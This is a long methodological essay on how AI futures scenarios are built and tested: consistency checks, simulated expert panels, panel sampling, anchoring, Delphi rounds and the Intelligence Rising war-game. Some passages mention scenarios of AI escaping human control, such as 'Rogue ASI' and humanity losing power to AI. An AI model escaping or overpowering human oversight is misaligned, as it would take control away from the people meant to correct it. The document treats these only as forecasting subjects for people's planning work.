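Suppose experts think that fast AI progress promotes high adoption (+2) and hinders low adoption (−2), while fierce public opposition does the reverse more strongly (−3 and +3). High adoption then has a balance of −1 and low adoption +1, so a scenario with fast progress, fierce opposition and low adoption passes the check for adoption. If the opposition is mild (−1 and +1), the balances are +1 and −1, and low adoption fails. A group checking factors in pairs might have ruled out fast progress with low adoption at the start, whereas the balances show the experts that this combination requires fierce opposition.

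The method requires a great many judgements. Influence can run in both directions, so it needs twice as many scores as there are pairwise checks. The table shows what each exercise would need. Its last row describes the German energy study that *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used to demonstrate the method.

| Exercise | Factors | Outcomes per factor | Combinations | Pairwise checks | Influence scores |
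|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 | 80 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 | 288 |
| UK, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 | 750 |
| German energy study | 15 | 3 | 14,348,907 | 945 | 1,890 |

Using the scores, a computer can start from any combination, move each factor to its best-supported outcome, and repeat until the combination stops changing or enters a loop. It can also add random errors to the scores and count how often a scenario stays consistent, which shows whether it depends on a few shaky judgements.

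Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test and still make a poor story. They also note that the method finds stable states and does not model a system breaking out of its usual pattern. That is a serious gap for AI, where some experts expect such a break. Cross-impact balance is better suited to slower processes with many interacting parts, such as adoption, regulation and energy supply, when the organisers have experts available for several days.

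### An expert panel played by one model

Few organisers can get experts for several days, so Ross and Ross propose simulating them. In their study, one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 factors that could shape Germany's energy transition to 2050, defined three outcomes for each, and supplied the influence scores with a confidence rating. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but also to agree on one answer for each item in the end.

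A program then used the scores to generate 10,000 pathways. Ten simulated stakeholders, including an industry group and a civil society group, compared four of these pathways and chose one. Three more simulated experts converted the chosen pathway into numbers for energy models. Anyone can inspect the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words.

The study had not been peer reviewed and reports no comparison with a human panel. It shows that a model can complete all the steps, but it offers no evidence that real experts would choose similar factors, give similar scores or disagree about the same things. Ross and Ross hope to avoid the dominant personalities and narrow membership of human groups, but one model with the same training plays all five people, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The instructions can also steer the result. The simulated stakeholders were told to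 prefer pathways that reached net zero, and they chose one.

A direct test would be to give human and simulated panels the same factors and compare their scores cell by cell. Until someone runs that test, a simulated panel is most useful as a rehearsal. An organiser could run the panel the week before a workshop to find ambiguous definitions, then discard its scores.

### Following events along a path

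*Scenario mapping* lays out the events that could lead to an outcome, whereas morphological analysis and cross-impact balance describe the outcome and leave scenario writers to invent those events afterwards. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed scenario mapping for human-level AI as an alternative to the single roadmap that the 2009 workshop had failed to produce. Participants draw a network of possible events or technical advances, with arrows showing which could lead to which. Paths can split and rejoin, so a small map can contain many scenarios. A map with four stages and two possible events at each needs only eight boxes but allows 16 paths.

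A map of this kind suits technical questions where order matters, such as whether AI needs better long-term memory before it can run research projects. Participants who favour different routes can draw all of them without agreeing on which is best. But drawing the map doesn't narrow the paths to a small set for a minister to read, so the organisers still have to pick a few and explain their choice.

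*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) automates both the search for paths and the choice between them. The analyst writes a formal model of the subject, setting out what kinds of event can happen, what each requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events and names the *drivers*, the factors whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The program then returns one story for each combination of driver values that it can reach within the event limit.

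A story must be consistent, give actors reasons for what they do, and connect its events. It must also change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation already expects. In a simplified version of Shell's oil problem, the two drivers were whether the oil producers stayed united and whether war broke out, which together gave four possible endings. One was the expected future, and another could not be reached within three events. The program found a story for each of the other two.

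Abdelwahed and colleagues also modelled conflict among six countries from 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events, the program found eight endings. Five of the pairs were at war in at least one ending, and three of those wars had broken out by the start of 2026. In a shipping case, the set of scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

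The authors built the models after these events had happened and do not present the results as a standalone test. The results also depend on the limit on events, as the conflict model gives five endings when the limit is four events and eleven when it is seven.

Neither case concerned AI, and the program can only use kinds of event that an analyst has already written down. The model's 65 kinds of action came from a standard catalogue of events in international conflict. AI development has no catalogue as settled, and its most important events may be ones that no analyst thought to include. The rule against expected endings could also remove a future where current trends continue, so an AI team should consider whether to switch it off. The approach is most promising for a well-understood part of the problem that changes often, such as chip supply or export controls, because rerunning the search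 takes little effort once the model exists.

### Where the narrowing goes wrong

If two of five axes always have matching outcomes, and each axis has two possible outcomes, the exercise has in effect four axes and 16 combinations, not 32. The UK scenarios of 2026 have a milder form of this problem. Adoption is at least 4 in every scenario where capability is 3 or more, so no scenario has highly capable AI that few organisations use. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could produce that future, with fewer job losses as a result. A department that tests its policy against all five scenarios will therefore not test it against that future. Before combining any axes, the organisers can ask of each pair whether knowing one outcome would change their estimate of the other. Where it would, they should make sure at least one scenario breaks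 the pattern.

A pair of outcomes may seem implausible only because it is unfamiliar. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research because it thought AI would not become a national security priority without that automation. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments have raced to build weapons that could not improve themselves, and the UK's Open Frontier scenario combines slow AI progress with rival American and Chinese spheres of influence, export controls and escalating cyberwarfare.

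The centre's rule about front-runners has a similar gap. The centre's table defines the US lead as narrow when the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. A Chinese company a year ahead of everyone else would meet that definition and also be a clear front-runner, so the combination the centre ruled out is possible. Elsewhere, the centre defines the same factor as a US lead of at least a year, which would make the combination possible for an American front-runner too.

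Outsiders can raise these objections only because the centre published its rules. A useful safeguard is to have someone try to write a paragraph explaining how a doubtful pair could come about, and to keep the pair if the explanation makes sense. The organisers should also record whether they removed a pair because it was contradictory, unlikely or unhelpful to readers, since new evidence can overturn the last two reasons but not the first.

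Asking experts to vote for the most interesting scenarios favours dramatic ones, and voting on each scenario separately does nothing to make the winners differ. Suppose 12 experts have five votes each, and five of the 13 candidates are variations on losing control of AI. If seven experts vote for those five, each gets seven votes and no other candidate can get more than five. All five scenarios in the final set would then be about losing control of AI. The UK's 2023 set was tilted further towards bad outcomes because the team deliberately left out largely favourable futures.

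Experts can vote on whole sets instead, or choose one scenario from each of several groups. It also helps to show them only each scenario's outcomes on the axes, before anyone has thought of a title like "AI 'Wild West'". Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, but at most four of these can all differ from one another on three or more axes. Any set of five must therefore contain two scenarios that share at least three outcomes, and the voters should know which two before they choose.

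## Choosing the participants

The result of a vote on scenarios depends on who votes. Choosing participants is therefore a sampling problem, and it is made harder because nobody has a complete list of people who understand AI. Even with such a list, a random sample would not suit a small panel. If one expert in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of 20 has a 12 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. For a panel of nine, the number of experts the OECD interviewed, the chance is 39 per cent. Organisers who want every serious view represented have to seek out people who hold each one. A panel chosen this way can't show how common each view is among experts.

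### The knowledge a panel needs

An exercise on AI development needs at least seven kinds of knowledge:

- People who build AI systems know which methods are working and what holds them up.
- People who evaluate systems know how a model can pass a test and still fail at the job.
- Forecasters can turn a vague expectation into a dated question with a probability.
- Economists can trace the effects on wages, prices and investment.
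- Security specialists know how attackers would use a system and where defences are weak.
- Officials know what a government can do and how long it takes.
- Workers and members of the public know what happens in a workplace or a household when new technology arrives.

Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. In *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, it calls for people who understand AI's technical path to work with people who understand how workers can influence technology.

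Gaps in a long list of participants are easy to miss. For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science drew on 20 government bodies, including the Food Standards Agency and the tax authority. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's unemployment benefits and job centres, was not among them, even though one of the five scenarios is about AI disrupting the workforce.

### Sampling views as well as professions

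A panel can cover every profession and still lean heavily towards one view of the future. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes three days of discussions, scenario exercises and simulations with policymakers, technologists, business leaders, faith communities, labour advocates and national security experts. In Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026), the organisers explain that they created the event because they believe AI has reached an inflection point. Someone who expects AI to level off has less reason to give up three days to attend. Counting the more than 150 guests by profession would not show whether such people stayed away.

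Profession and outlook are also related. The Government Office for Science noted in 2023 that many experts doubted AGI would arrive soon, while others, including some who build frontier models, were more optimistic. Adding company researchers to a panel may therefore also add people who expect fast progress. If every engineer on the panel expects fast progress and every economist expects slow progress, nobody can tell whether they disagree because of what they know or their general outlook. It helps to recruit a few exceptions, such as an engineer who expects a slowdown and an economist who expects explosive growth.

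Seven kinds of knowledge and two outlooks make 14 combinations, so a panel of 20 can cover them all with six places left over. Three outlooks would make 21, so some participants would have to cover two kinds of knowledge.

Organisers can learn candidates' outlooks by sending them a short questionnaire before choosing the panel. A question that specifies a date and asks for a number works better than asking people whether they are optimists or sceptics. The questionnaire should also ask people to explain their answers, because two people can give the same answer for different reasons.

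### How the balance of a panel changes its findings

Suppose the organisers ask 20 people how likely it is that, by December 2030, an AI system will complete a 40-hour software project four times out of five. Everyone who expects fast progress answers 80 per cent, and everyone who expects slow progress answers 20 per cent.

| Panel (fast, slow) | Vote on whether it is likely | Average | Median | Fast group | Slow group |
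|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 6 | 14 to 6 in favour | 62% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 10, 10 | Tied | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 6, 14 | 14 to 6 against | 38% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The first panel would produce the headline that experts think the event likely by more than two to one. The second would produce the headline that experts are evenly split. No individual has a different view in the two cases, and no new evidence has arrived. If *k* of the *n* participants are in the fast group, the average is

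average = *S* + (*F* − *S*) × *k*/*n*

where *F* and *S* are the fast and slow groups' answers. Here, each place that goes to a fast-progress expert instead of a slow-progress one raises the average by 3 percentage points. The median can be even more sensitive. Changing one place in the balanced panel, to make it 11 and 9, moves the median from 50 to 80 per cent.

In all three rows, people who expect fast progress say 80 per cent and people who expect slow progress say 20, so results reported by group stay the same. Reporting by group also gives readers more information, because nobody on the panel believes the average of 50 per cent.

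An answer of 50 per cent isn't right just because the panel is balanced. If only a tenth of the field expected slow progress, a panel of 10 and 10 would give that minority a good hearing but greatly exaggerate its size. Organisers who want to know how common a view is need a survey. Real answers are also more spread out than in this example, so each group's results depend on where the organisers draw the line between fast and slow. Publishing all 20 answers without names lets readers choose a different dividing line.

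### Three real panels

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government for its 2023 scenarios and a companion paper on risks. It names 29 external experts with their employers. Thirteen of them were from Google DeepMind (six, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI (four), and the University of Birmingham or the city's hospital trust (three). Two others had posts at technology companies, one at IBM and one at both Anthropic and New York University. None of the 29 was at OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the year before.

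Readers can make these counts only because the office published the names. The office doesn't say how many of its experts expected fast or slow progress, or how many voted on the 13 candidate scenarios. The number of voters matters because six colleagues from one company could swing a vote among 12 people far more easily than one among 70.

The UK list also includes Nick Jennings, one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios, and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper. Any agreement between the two exercises is therefore not entirely independent.

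Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing AI's economic gains, brought together 46 people for the second panel in Washington in July 2026. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, about a third were from industry, including frontier AI companies. Most of the others were from unions and civil society organisations, with several guests from international and development bodies. The participants considered a "Slow" and a "Fast" future for 2030, based partly on the OECD's trajectories, and asked which actions started in 2026 would help in both.

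This mix of participants suits a discussion of policies for work, but it affects the votes. Wider collective bargaining was one of the more popular proposals for the United States, as one would expect with so many union and civil society participants. If everyone from industry opposed a proposal and everyone else supported it, it would still win by about two to one. Partnership on AI's summary lists the popular proposals but not how each sector voted.

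The summary separates the discussion about the United States from the one about the rest of the world, which shows a difference that a single ranking would have hidden. The US participants generally gave priority to training in both futures. Those in the global discussion tended to see training as most useful in the Slow future, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one.

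The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Partnership on AI chose the rule so that people could speak candidly. Organisers can still publish vote totals for industry and labour if each group is large enough to keep its members anonymous.

The third panel consisted of 32 members of the public. The Government Office for Science commissioned the research company Thinks to hold workshops with them in three locations, separately from the experts. Thinks selected them for a range of opinions on AI as well as backgrounds, which the office doesn't report doing with its experts. Each participant attended one workshop in person and another online.

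These participants put safety ahead of capability and preferred the scenario "AI Disappoints" to the other four. However, the scenarios were designed to focus on problems, and the office acknowledges that this probably made risks easier to talk about than benefits. Even a random sample of 32 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the workshops are better evidence of people's reasons than of how many people share them.

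Some of those reasons were useful criticism. In the scenario about workforce disruption, participants wondered how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. An economist would also want an answer to that question, though the office describes it as confusion. If members of the public had joined the exercise earlier, they could have asked the authors while the scenario was still a draft.

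### Letting non-experts write the scenarios

The UK participants discussed scenarios that other people had written. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) examined how often researchers give non-experts a larger role. They reviewed 59 works from a major computing library, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21 of these works. They define experts as people with a professional background in the technology or in the field where people would use it.

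Three of the works involved no outside participants. The table shows who wrote the scenarios in the other 56.

| What participants could do | Works | Experts alone | Non-experts alone | Both | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult: rank or comment on what researchers had prepared | 21 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Include: alter what researchers had prepared | 13 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Collaborate: help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
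| Own: design the process and decide the outcome | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Participants controlled the process in only 5 of the 59 works, and non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in all five. In one of them, ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed what technology they wanted there. Across all levels of participation, non-experts alone wrote the scenarios in 12 works, about a fifth of the total. The UK public workshops come closest to the "consult" level.

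Barnett and colleagues looked only at computing research, so their figures don't show what governments usually do. They also didn't test whether scenarios by non-experts were more plausible or useful than those by experts.

Collecting scenarios from non-experts can be inexpensive. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected 156 scenarios through an online survey of people living in the European Union. A third of the writers were news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. Each wrote a story of roughly 300 words, set five years ahead, about how generative AI could harm the news. Each writer received £11, and the best tenth received a £2 bonus, for a total of less than £1,800 before the survey platform's fees.

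Nearly every scenario described a decline in the quality of news, and all three groups wrote about job losses. But news consumers often described harm to people's mental health or reputation, which the other groups seldom mentioned, and the few scenarios about security came mainly from the technology workers. A panel of only technology workers might have largely overlooked harm to well-being.

Part of this difference may come from the instruction for each group to choose a main character from among its own members. A story about a news reader is more likely to describe that reader's distress. Kieslich and colleagues also asked only for risks and negative impacts, so the scenarios don't show whether the writers expected AI to do more harm than good.

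Recruiting many writers doesn't guarantee a broad range of people. The researchers excluded 20 scenarios that were off the subject and 17 that showed at least two signs of AI writing or haste, such as finishing in under 20 minutes. Their exclusions removed a third of the news consumers' scenarios but only about a sixth of the technology workers'. Of the 119 remaining writers, 106 were white and 84 had a degree.

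### Invitations, refusals and money

A panel can become lopsided without anyone intending it. Suppose an organiser starts with five acquaintances who all expect fast progress and asks each to suggest two more people. If four out of five suggestions share the outlook of the person making them, an average of 13 of the 15 panel members will expect fast progress. A better method is to start with people who disagree and ask each to name the most capable person on the other side.

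A balanced list of invitations can still produce an unbalanced panel if one group refuses more often. If organisers invite 20 experts who expect fast progress and 20 sceptics, and 70 per cent of the first group accept but only 30 per cent of the second, they end up with the panel of 14 and 6 in the example. Sceptics may well refuse more often, since an exercise about rapid AI progress can look like a waste of their time. Organisers can keep inviting people until both groups are full, but the sceptics who accept may hold milder views than those who refused. Emailing the main question to everyone who declines, and asking for an answer with a sentence or two of reasons, would show whether their views differ from those of the participants.

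Payment also affects who takes part. When Kieslich and colleagues piloted their survey, a disproportionate number of respondents came from lower-income countries, where a fixed fee is worth more, so the researchers set quotas for three groups of countries, divided by average salary. An unpaid two-day workshop probably has the opposite effect, because a company or research centre keeps paying the staff it sends, while a freelance illustrator or a warehouse worker may lose two days' income. Paying people who attend in their own time is a cheap way to keep them on the panel.

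### Interests and expertise

Whoever funds an exercise can influence it by choosing the question or suggesting whom to invite, even without commenting on the scenarios. Participants have interests too. Company researchers may own shares that rise when people expect fast progress, academics may depend on grants for a rival approach, and unions and campaign groups pay their staff to argue a case.

Excluding everyone with a stake in AI would also exclude many of the people who know most about it. In 2023 the Government Office for Science assumed that models would become more capable, partly because industry experts suggested the next generation would use about ten times as much computing power. Those experts were in the best position to know, but their industry benefits when investors believe such claims. The sensible course is to hear this evidence, say who supplied it, and look for support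 from someone with nothing to gain.

People also disagree about whether technical experts or trained forecasters are better judges of AI progress. Technical experts know what developers are trying and can explain why it might work, but building systems gives them little practice in estimating dates or probabilities. Trained forecasters have that practice, and the best of them have good records on questions that have since been resolved. Most of those questions were about politics or economics and were resolved within a year or two, so the skill may not carry over to a technology that could depart from past patterns. Almost no forecasts about advanced AI have been checked against outcomes, which makes it hard to settle the dispute by comparing results. The Forecasting Research Institute has had experts and forecasters debate AI risk with each other.

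Scenario organisers can include both technical experts and forecasters. The experts can propose the steps in a scenario, and the forecasters can ask how often similar steps have happened on time. If both groups give probabilities, the organisers should report them separately, for the same reason as with the fast and slow groups.

### What to disclose about a panel

Anyone publishing the results of an exercise should state:

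- how many people the organisers invited, how many accepted and how many withdrew, by profession and by the pace of progress they expected;
- how the organisers found them, and how many they already knew;
- the participants' names and employers or, if the exercise is confidential, the number from each sector and the largest number from any one organisation;
- who wrote the scenarios, who reviewed them and who voted;
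- who funded the exercise, what the participants were paid, and which of them had relevant shares, grants or jobs;
- how many contributions the organisers removed from each group, and why;
- which participants also worked on other exercises that the authors cite in support;
- the exact wording of each question, with the size of each group, its results and the individual answers without names.

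## Running the workshop and writing the scenarios

A balanced panel can still produce a lopsided result if the first confident speaker sets the range of views for everyone else. Organisers can prevent this by having participants write down their views before hearing anyone else's, and by recording the disagreements that remain at the end.

### The order of work

Suppose seven experts would privately name 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2055 as the year AI will match humans at most cognitive work. The median is 2036. Now suppose they answer aloud, and each of the others moves their answer halfway towards the first one given. If the expert who expects 2029 speaks first, the median falls to 2032 or 2033. If the one who expects 2055 speaks first, it rises to 2045 or 2046. In both cases the gap between the earliest and latest answers shrinks from 26 years to 13, so the experts seem to agree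 more than they do. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial figure *anchoring*.

The following order of work protects against anchoring and several other problems.

1. Everyone reads the same short paper in advance, covering the question, the definitions and the main evidence. Avin warns that gaps in what participants know can slow a role-play or derail it, and the same is true of most discussions.
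2. Participants privately write down their estimates, with a sentence or two of reasons. This prevents anchoring on the first speaker and gives the organisers a baseline for measuring later changes.
3. Participants each draft a scenario alone. When a group drafts together, the most senior or fluent member tends to supply the plot.
4. Groups of three review the drafts. In an hour-long plenary, 24 people get two and a half minutes each, while in a group of three they get 20. Nobody should have to review their own manager.
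5. The authors revise their own scenarios and keep both versions. Because they decide which criticisms to accept, a forceful reviewer can't edit away an unusual view.
6. The plenary compares the scenarios. The facilitator starts with views that few people hold and calls on the most senior people last.
7. Participants give final estimates privately, and anyone who disagrees with the summary writes a short dissent, which the organisers publish unedited. Otherwise a minority view can disappear behind the words "participants agreed".

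Having participants read the same paper beforehand clears up disputes about definitions, but not the deeper differences over how research works that divided the CSET workshop. The paper can also anchor their private estimates, which may cluster around 2032 if it predicts human-level AI by then. To avoid this, organisers can leave forecasts out of the paper or collect a first estimate before sending it.

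Writing in silence also helps because nobody can interrupt or talk over anyone else. *AI Forecasting Online Workshop*, an invitation to a group forecasting event, describes a format where participants do much of the work silently in a shared document. Participants may still copy the first number they see on the page, so the organisers should hide the estimates until everyone has entered one.

### Anonymous rounds

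The *Delphi method*, developed at RAND in the 1950s, achieves some of this without a meeting. A facilitator sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately, and then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers. The process usually takes two or three rounds. *Scale is all you need*, which describes a synthetic biology workshop that adapted Delphi, explains that the repeated questions are meant to refine both the experts' beliefs and their reasons for them.

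When contributions are anonymous, participants can't tell a doctoral student's argument from a chief executive's, so rank doesn't affect how they judge it. Experts can also change their minds without losing face.

However, the summary can become a new anchor. If the expert who expects 2055 learns that the median is 2036 and moves to 2042, a good argument may have changed their mind, or they may dislike being the outlier. To find out which, the facilitator can send out the full spread of answers and ask everyone who moves to say which argument persuaded them. If estimates converge and nobody can name an argument, the organisers should give the first-round answers more weight.

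Delphi is slow, and experts can't quickly question each other about a step in a scenario. A practical compromise is to run one anonymous round before the workshop and another after it, and to use the workshop itself to review scenarios.

### Writing one's own path to superintelligence

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, published on the online forum LessWrong, describes a workshop built around individual writing. The research group AI Impacts had already tried a simpler version. In its invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the group asked people to write a short story about the future of AI, criticise the implausible parts of each other's stories, then revise their own and repeat. A critic might ask, for example, whether the US government would really stand by at a certain point in the story. The group said that participants needed no literary talent.

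The LessWrong workshop had three sessions. In the first, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios. The third was for open discussion and further revision, followed by feedback.

During the review, participants imagined that someone else's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then gave their new median date for superintelligence. They answered similar questions about the chances of humanity losing power to AI and of a good future. The table shows how this might work for a reviewer whose colleague expects superintelligence in 2030. The stages and dates are invented.

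| Events the reviewer has seen come true | Reviewer's median date for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Stage 1: AI completes week-long software projects | 2043 |
| Stage 2: AI does half the research tasks at a leading company | 2040 |
| Stage 3: Research at that company goes three times faster | 2031 |
| Stage 4: The company's AI designs its own successor | 2030 |

The reviewer's date moves by nine years at stage 3 and by no more than three at any other stage. So the two people disagree mainly about whether automating research tasks makes research much faster. If they had compared only their dates, 2030 and 2045, they might have spent the hour arguing about software projects instead.

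Such answers can also expose contradictions within one person's views. The check is easier with the chance of an event by a fixed date than with medians:

P(*A*) = P(*A* if *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*A* if not *S*) × P(not *S*)

Here *A* is superintelligence by 2035 and *S* is the scenario coming true up to stage 3. Suppose a participant puts *A* at 30 per cent overall, and at 60 per cent if *S* happens. If they give *S* a 40 per cent chance, it contributes 24 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 6 imply a 10 per cent chance of *A* if *S* doesn't happen. But if they give *S* a 60 per cent chance, it contributes 36 points, which is more than the total, so at least one of their three numbers has to change.

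### The organisers' lessons

Twenty-three people completed the feedback survey, and nearly all thought the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, so the organisers suggested that a workshop with much more writing might work better. One organiser, Eli, thought the pilot's main value was getting people to do something they already wanted to do. He also suspected that a similar format could be substantially better than the pilot.

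The survey measured satisfaction, not whether people's judgement improved. People may enjoy clarifying their own ideas more than hearing criticism of them, even if the criticism improves the scenario more. Comparing each person's estimates and drafts before and after the discussion would be a better test.

Two people then ran a modified version for AISST, a student AI safety group. Participants spent two hours reading and discussing, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small groups. The organisers dropped the original step in which participants answered questions about superintelligence and doom at the end of each other's scenarios, and thought this was an improvement. They added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks for 31 January 2025, but there was not enough time for so many, and they later said they would have used about three. Three benchmarks with a fixed date are still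 worth including, because organisers can then check part of each scenario within months.

The LessWrong organisers published their instructions, with notes on what they would change, and later a template for a simplified version. They also shared six of the scenarios, three of them anonymously. They stated that nobody had used proprietary information, although some participants worked in the AI industry.

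Sharing the scenarios allowed strangers to check them. Specific figures help, because a reader can't recalculate a vague statement that companies will use far more computing power. One reader recalculated a figure in a participant's notes and found that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a month at half their peak speed would perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, close to an outside estimate of 7.7 × 10^25 for training Google's Gemini Ultra model.

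### Reacting to scenarios that the organisers supply

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The participants received a background paper in advance, discussed ready-made scenarios in facilitated groups, and met for a closing plenary. They could later comment on a draft of the report.

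The organisers had combined five capability trajectories, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. Of the 30 combinations, they developed five for 2030:

- In "AI Stall", capabilities barely improve but AI becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls just short of human-level generality, and a breakthrough could come at any time.
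- In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments control superintelligent systems.
- In "Hyperpower", only one does.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody can control a superintelligent system.

Only a fifth of the 30 combinations involve superintelligence, but three of the five scenarios do. The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a government's plans, but it weakens the workshop's main finding that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Participants who spend most of the day discussing superintelligence will naturally recommend preparing for it.

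The scenarios also settled in advance the disputed question of how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The organisers expected it to follow almost immediately, so they left out futures where AI reaches human level and stays there until 2030. Participants writing their own scenarios would have had to explain how human-level AI leads to superintelligence, but the Ottawa groups started from scenarios that already assumed it does.

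Supplied scenarios make comparison easier. In two versions of Hyperpower, the only major difference was whether the United States or China had the superintelligent system. With the US in control, participants debated both benefits and dangers, including a nuclear attack by a rival trying to stop it. With China in control, participants identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Some of the contrast comes from Canada's alliance with the United States, which several participants mentioned. Giving both versions to the same people, in random order, would show how much of the contrast comes from which country controls the system and how much from differences between the groups of participants.

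The written record is detailed but hard to evaluate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise each discussion and describe some disagreements, for example over whether a superintelligent system could solve problems that persist for lack of political will. But they mostly attribute opinions to "some", "several" or "many" participants, include no separate dissents, and note that the report does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. The published text also compares 2030 with 2026 and cites work from 2026, which shows that they updated the scenarios after the workshop. Organisers should also publish the original background paper so readers can see what participants were reacting to.

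### What writing reveals

Writing a scenario can test views that people state confidently but have never spelled out. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, they may find that an abstract view is hard to make concrete, that two of their beliefs are incompatible, or that a question that seemed minor is important. For example, someone might expect both superintelligence by 2030 and little government involvement. When they write the stage where one company gains an overwhelming military advantage, they have to explain why its government does nothing. Someone reacting to a finished scenario can accept or reject that stage without noticing the conflict in their own views.

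Asking people to write what they expect may also leave out futures that they all consider unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the AI Stall scenario highly unrealistic, but it led the Ottawa participants to one of their most useful ideas, that wider adoption could transform national security even if AI itself hardly improved. Officials who know little about AI may also need a ready-made scenario to get started.

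In a full-day workshop, the organisers can use both methods. Participants should write their own scenarios in the morning, before the supplied ones can influence them, and spend the afternoon on supplied scenarios that cover futures nobody wrote about.

### Playing companies and governments

Whoever writes a scenario controls everyone in it, and may have rivals cooperate just to make the plot work. In a *role-play*, participants act as companies and governments, so a rival can refuse to cooperate, cheat or attack.

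Avin concluded in his survey of methods that realistic role-play was receiving too little attention, and he helped create the game Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

In the version used for the published results, each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects. The limit of two actions forces players to prioritise. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using judgement, dice and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

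Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report the facilitators' conclusions from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024:

- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
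- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one party usually broke it.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused, and global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- Games often went better when players coordinated, or paused before anyone had built the most advanced systems.

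These results show how a decision can look reasonable to one team and still make everyone less safe. A government that fears permanent domination may see an attack as self-defence, while the company it attacks sees its speed as the best protection. As the game went on, players usually shifted their priorities from privacy, disinformation and bias to catastrophic risks.

### Why one game says little about likelihood

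If a share *p* of similar groups would make a certain choice, the chance that *n* independent groups all make it is *p*^*n*. One game that ends in an attack therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only values of *p* below 5 per cent. Four games that all end in an attack rule out values below 47 per cent, and 20 such games rule out values below 86 per cent.

RAND ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times with different participants. They played senior US national security officials advising the president after a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. When the starting situation stays the same, differences between runs come from the participants and their discussion. But even if all four groups made the same choice, it could still be one that fewer than half of similar groups would make.

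Intelligence Rising has many more games, but they are not independent samples of the real world. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality and gave teams ways to win by accumulating power, so the rules encourage racing. The facilitator's judgement affects most outcomes, and a dice roll often decides whether the final system is safe, so two groups that make the same decisions can get opposite endings.

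The players were also an unusual group. Most games came through word of mouth, 21 of the 43 took place in the UK, and many players worked in AI or were training to do so. The players representing China tended to take safety seriously and act consistently. Most players were from Europe and North America, so this is much stronger evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese leaders than of what those leaders would do.

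Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The three facilitators whose reflections they report also helped design the game and write the paper, and they exchanged lessons along the way. They completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence relies on memory.

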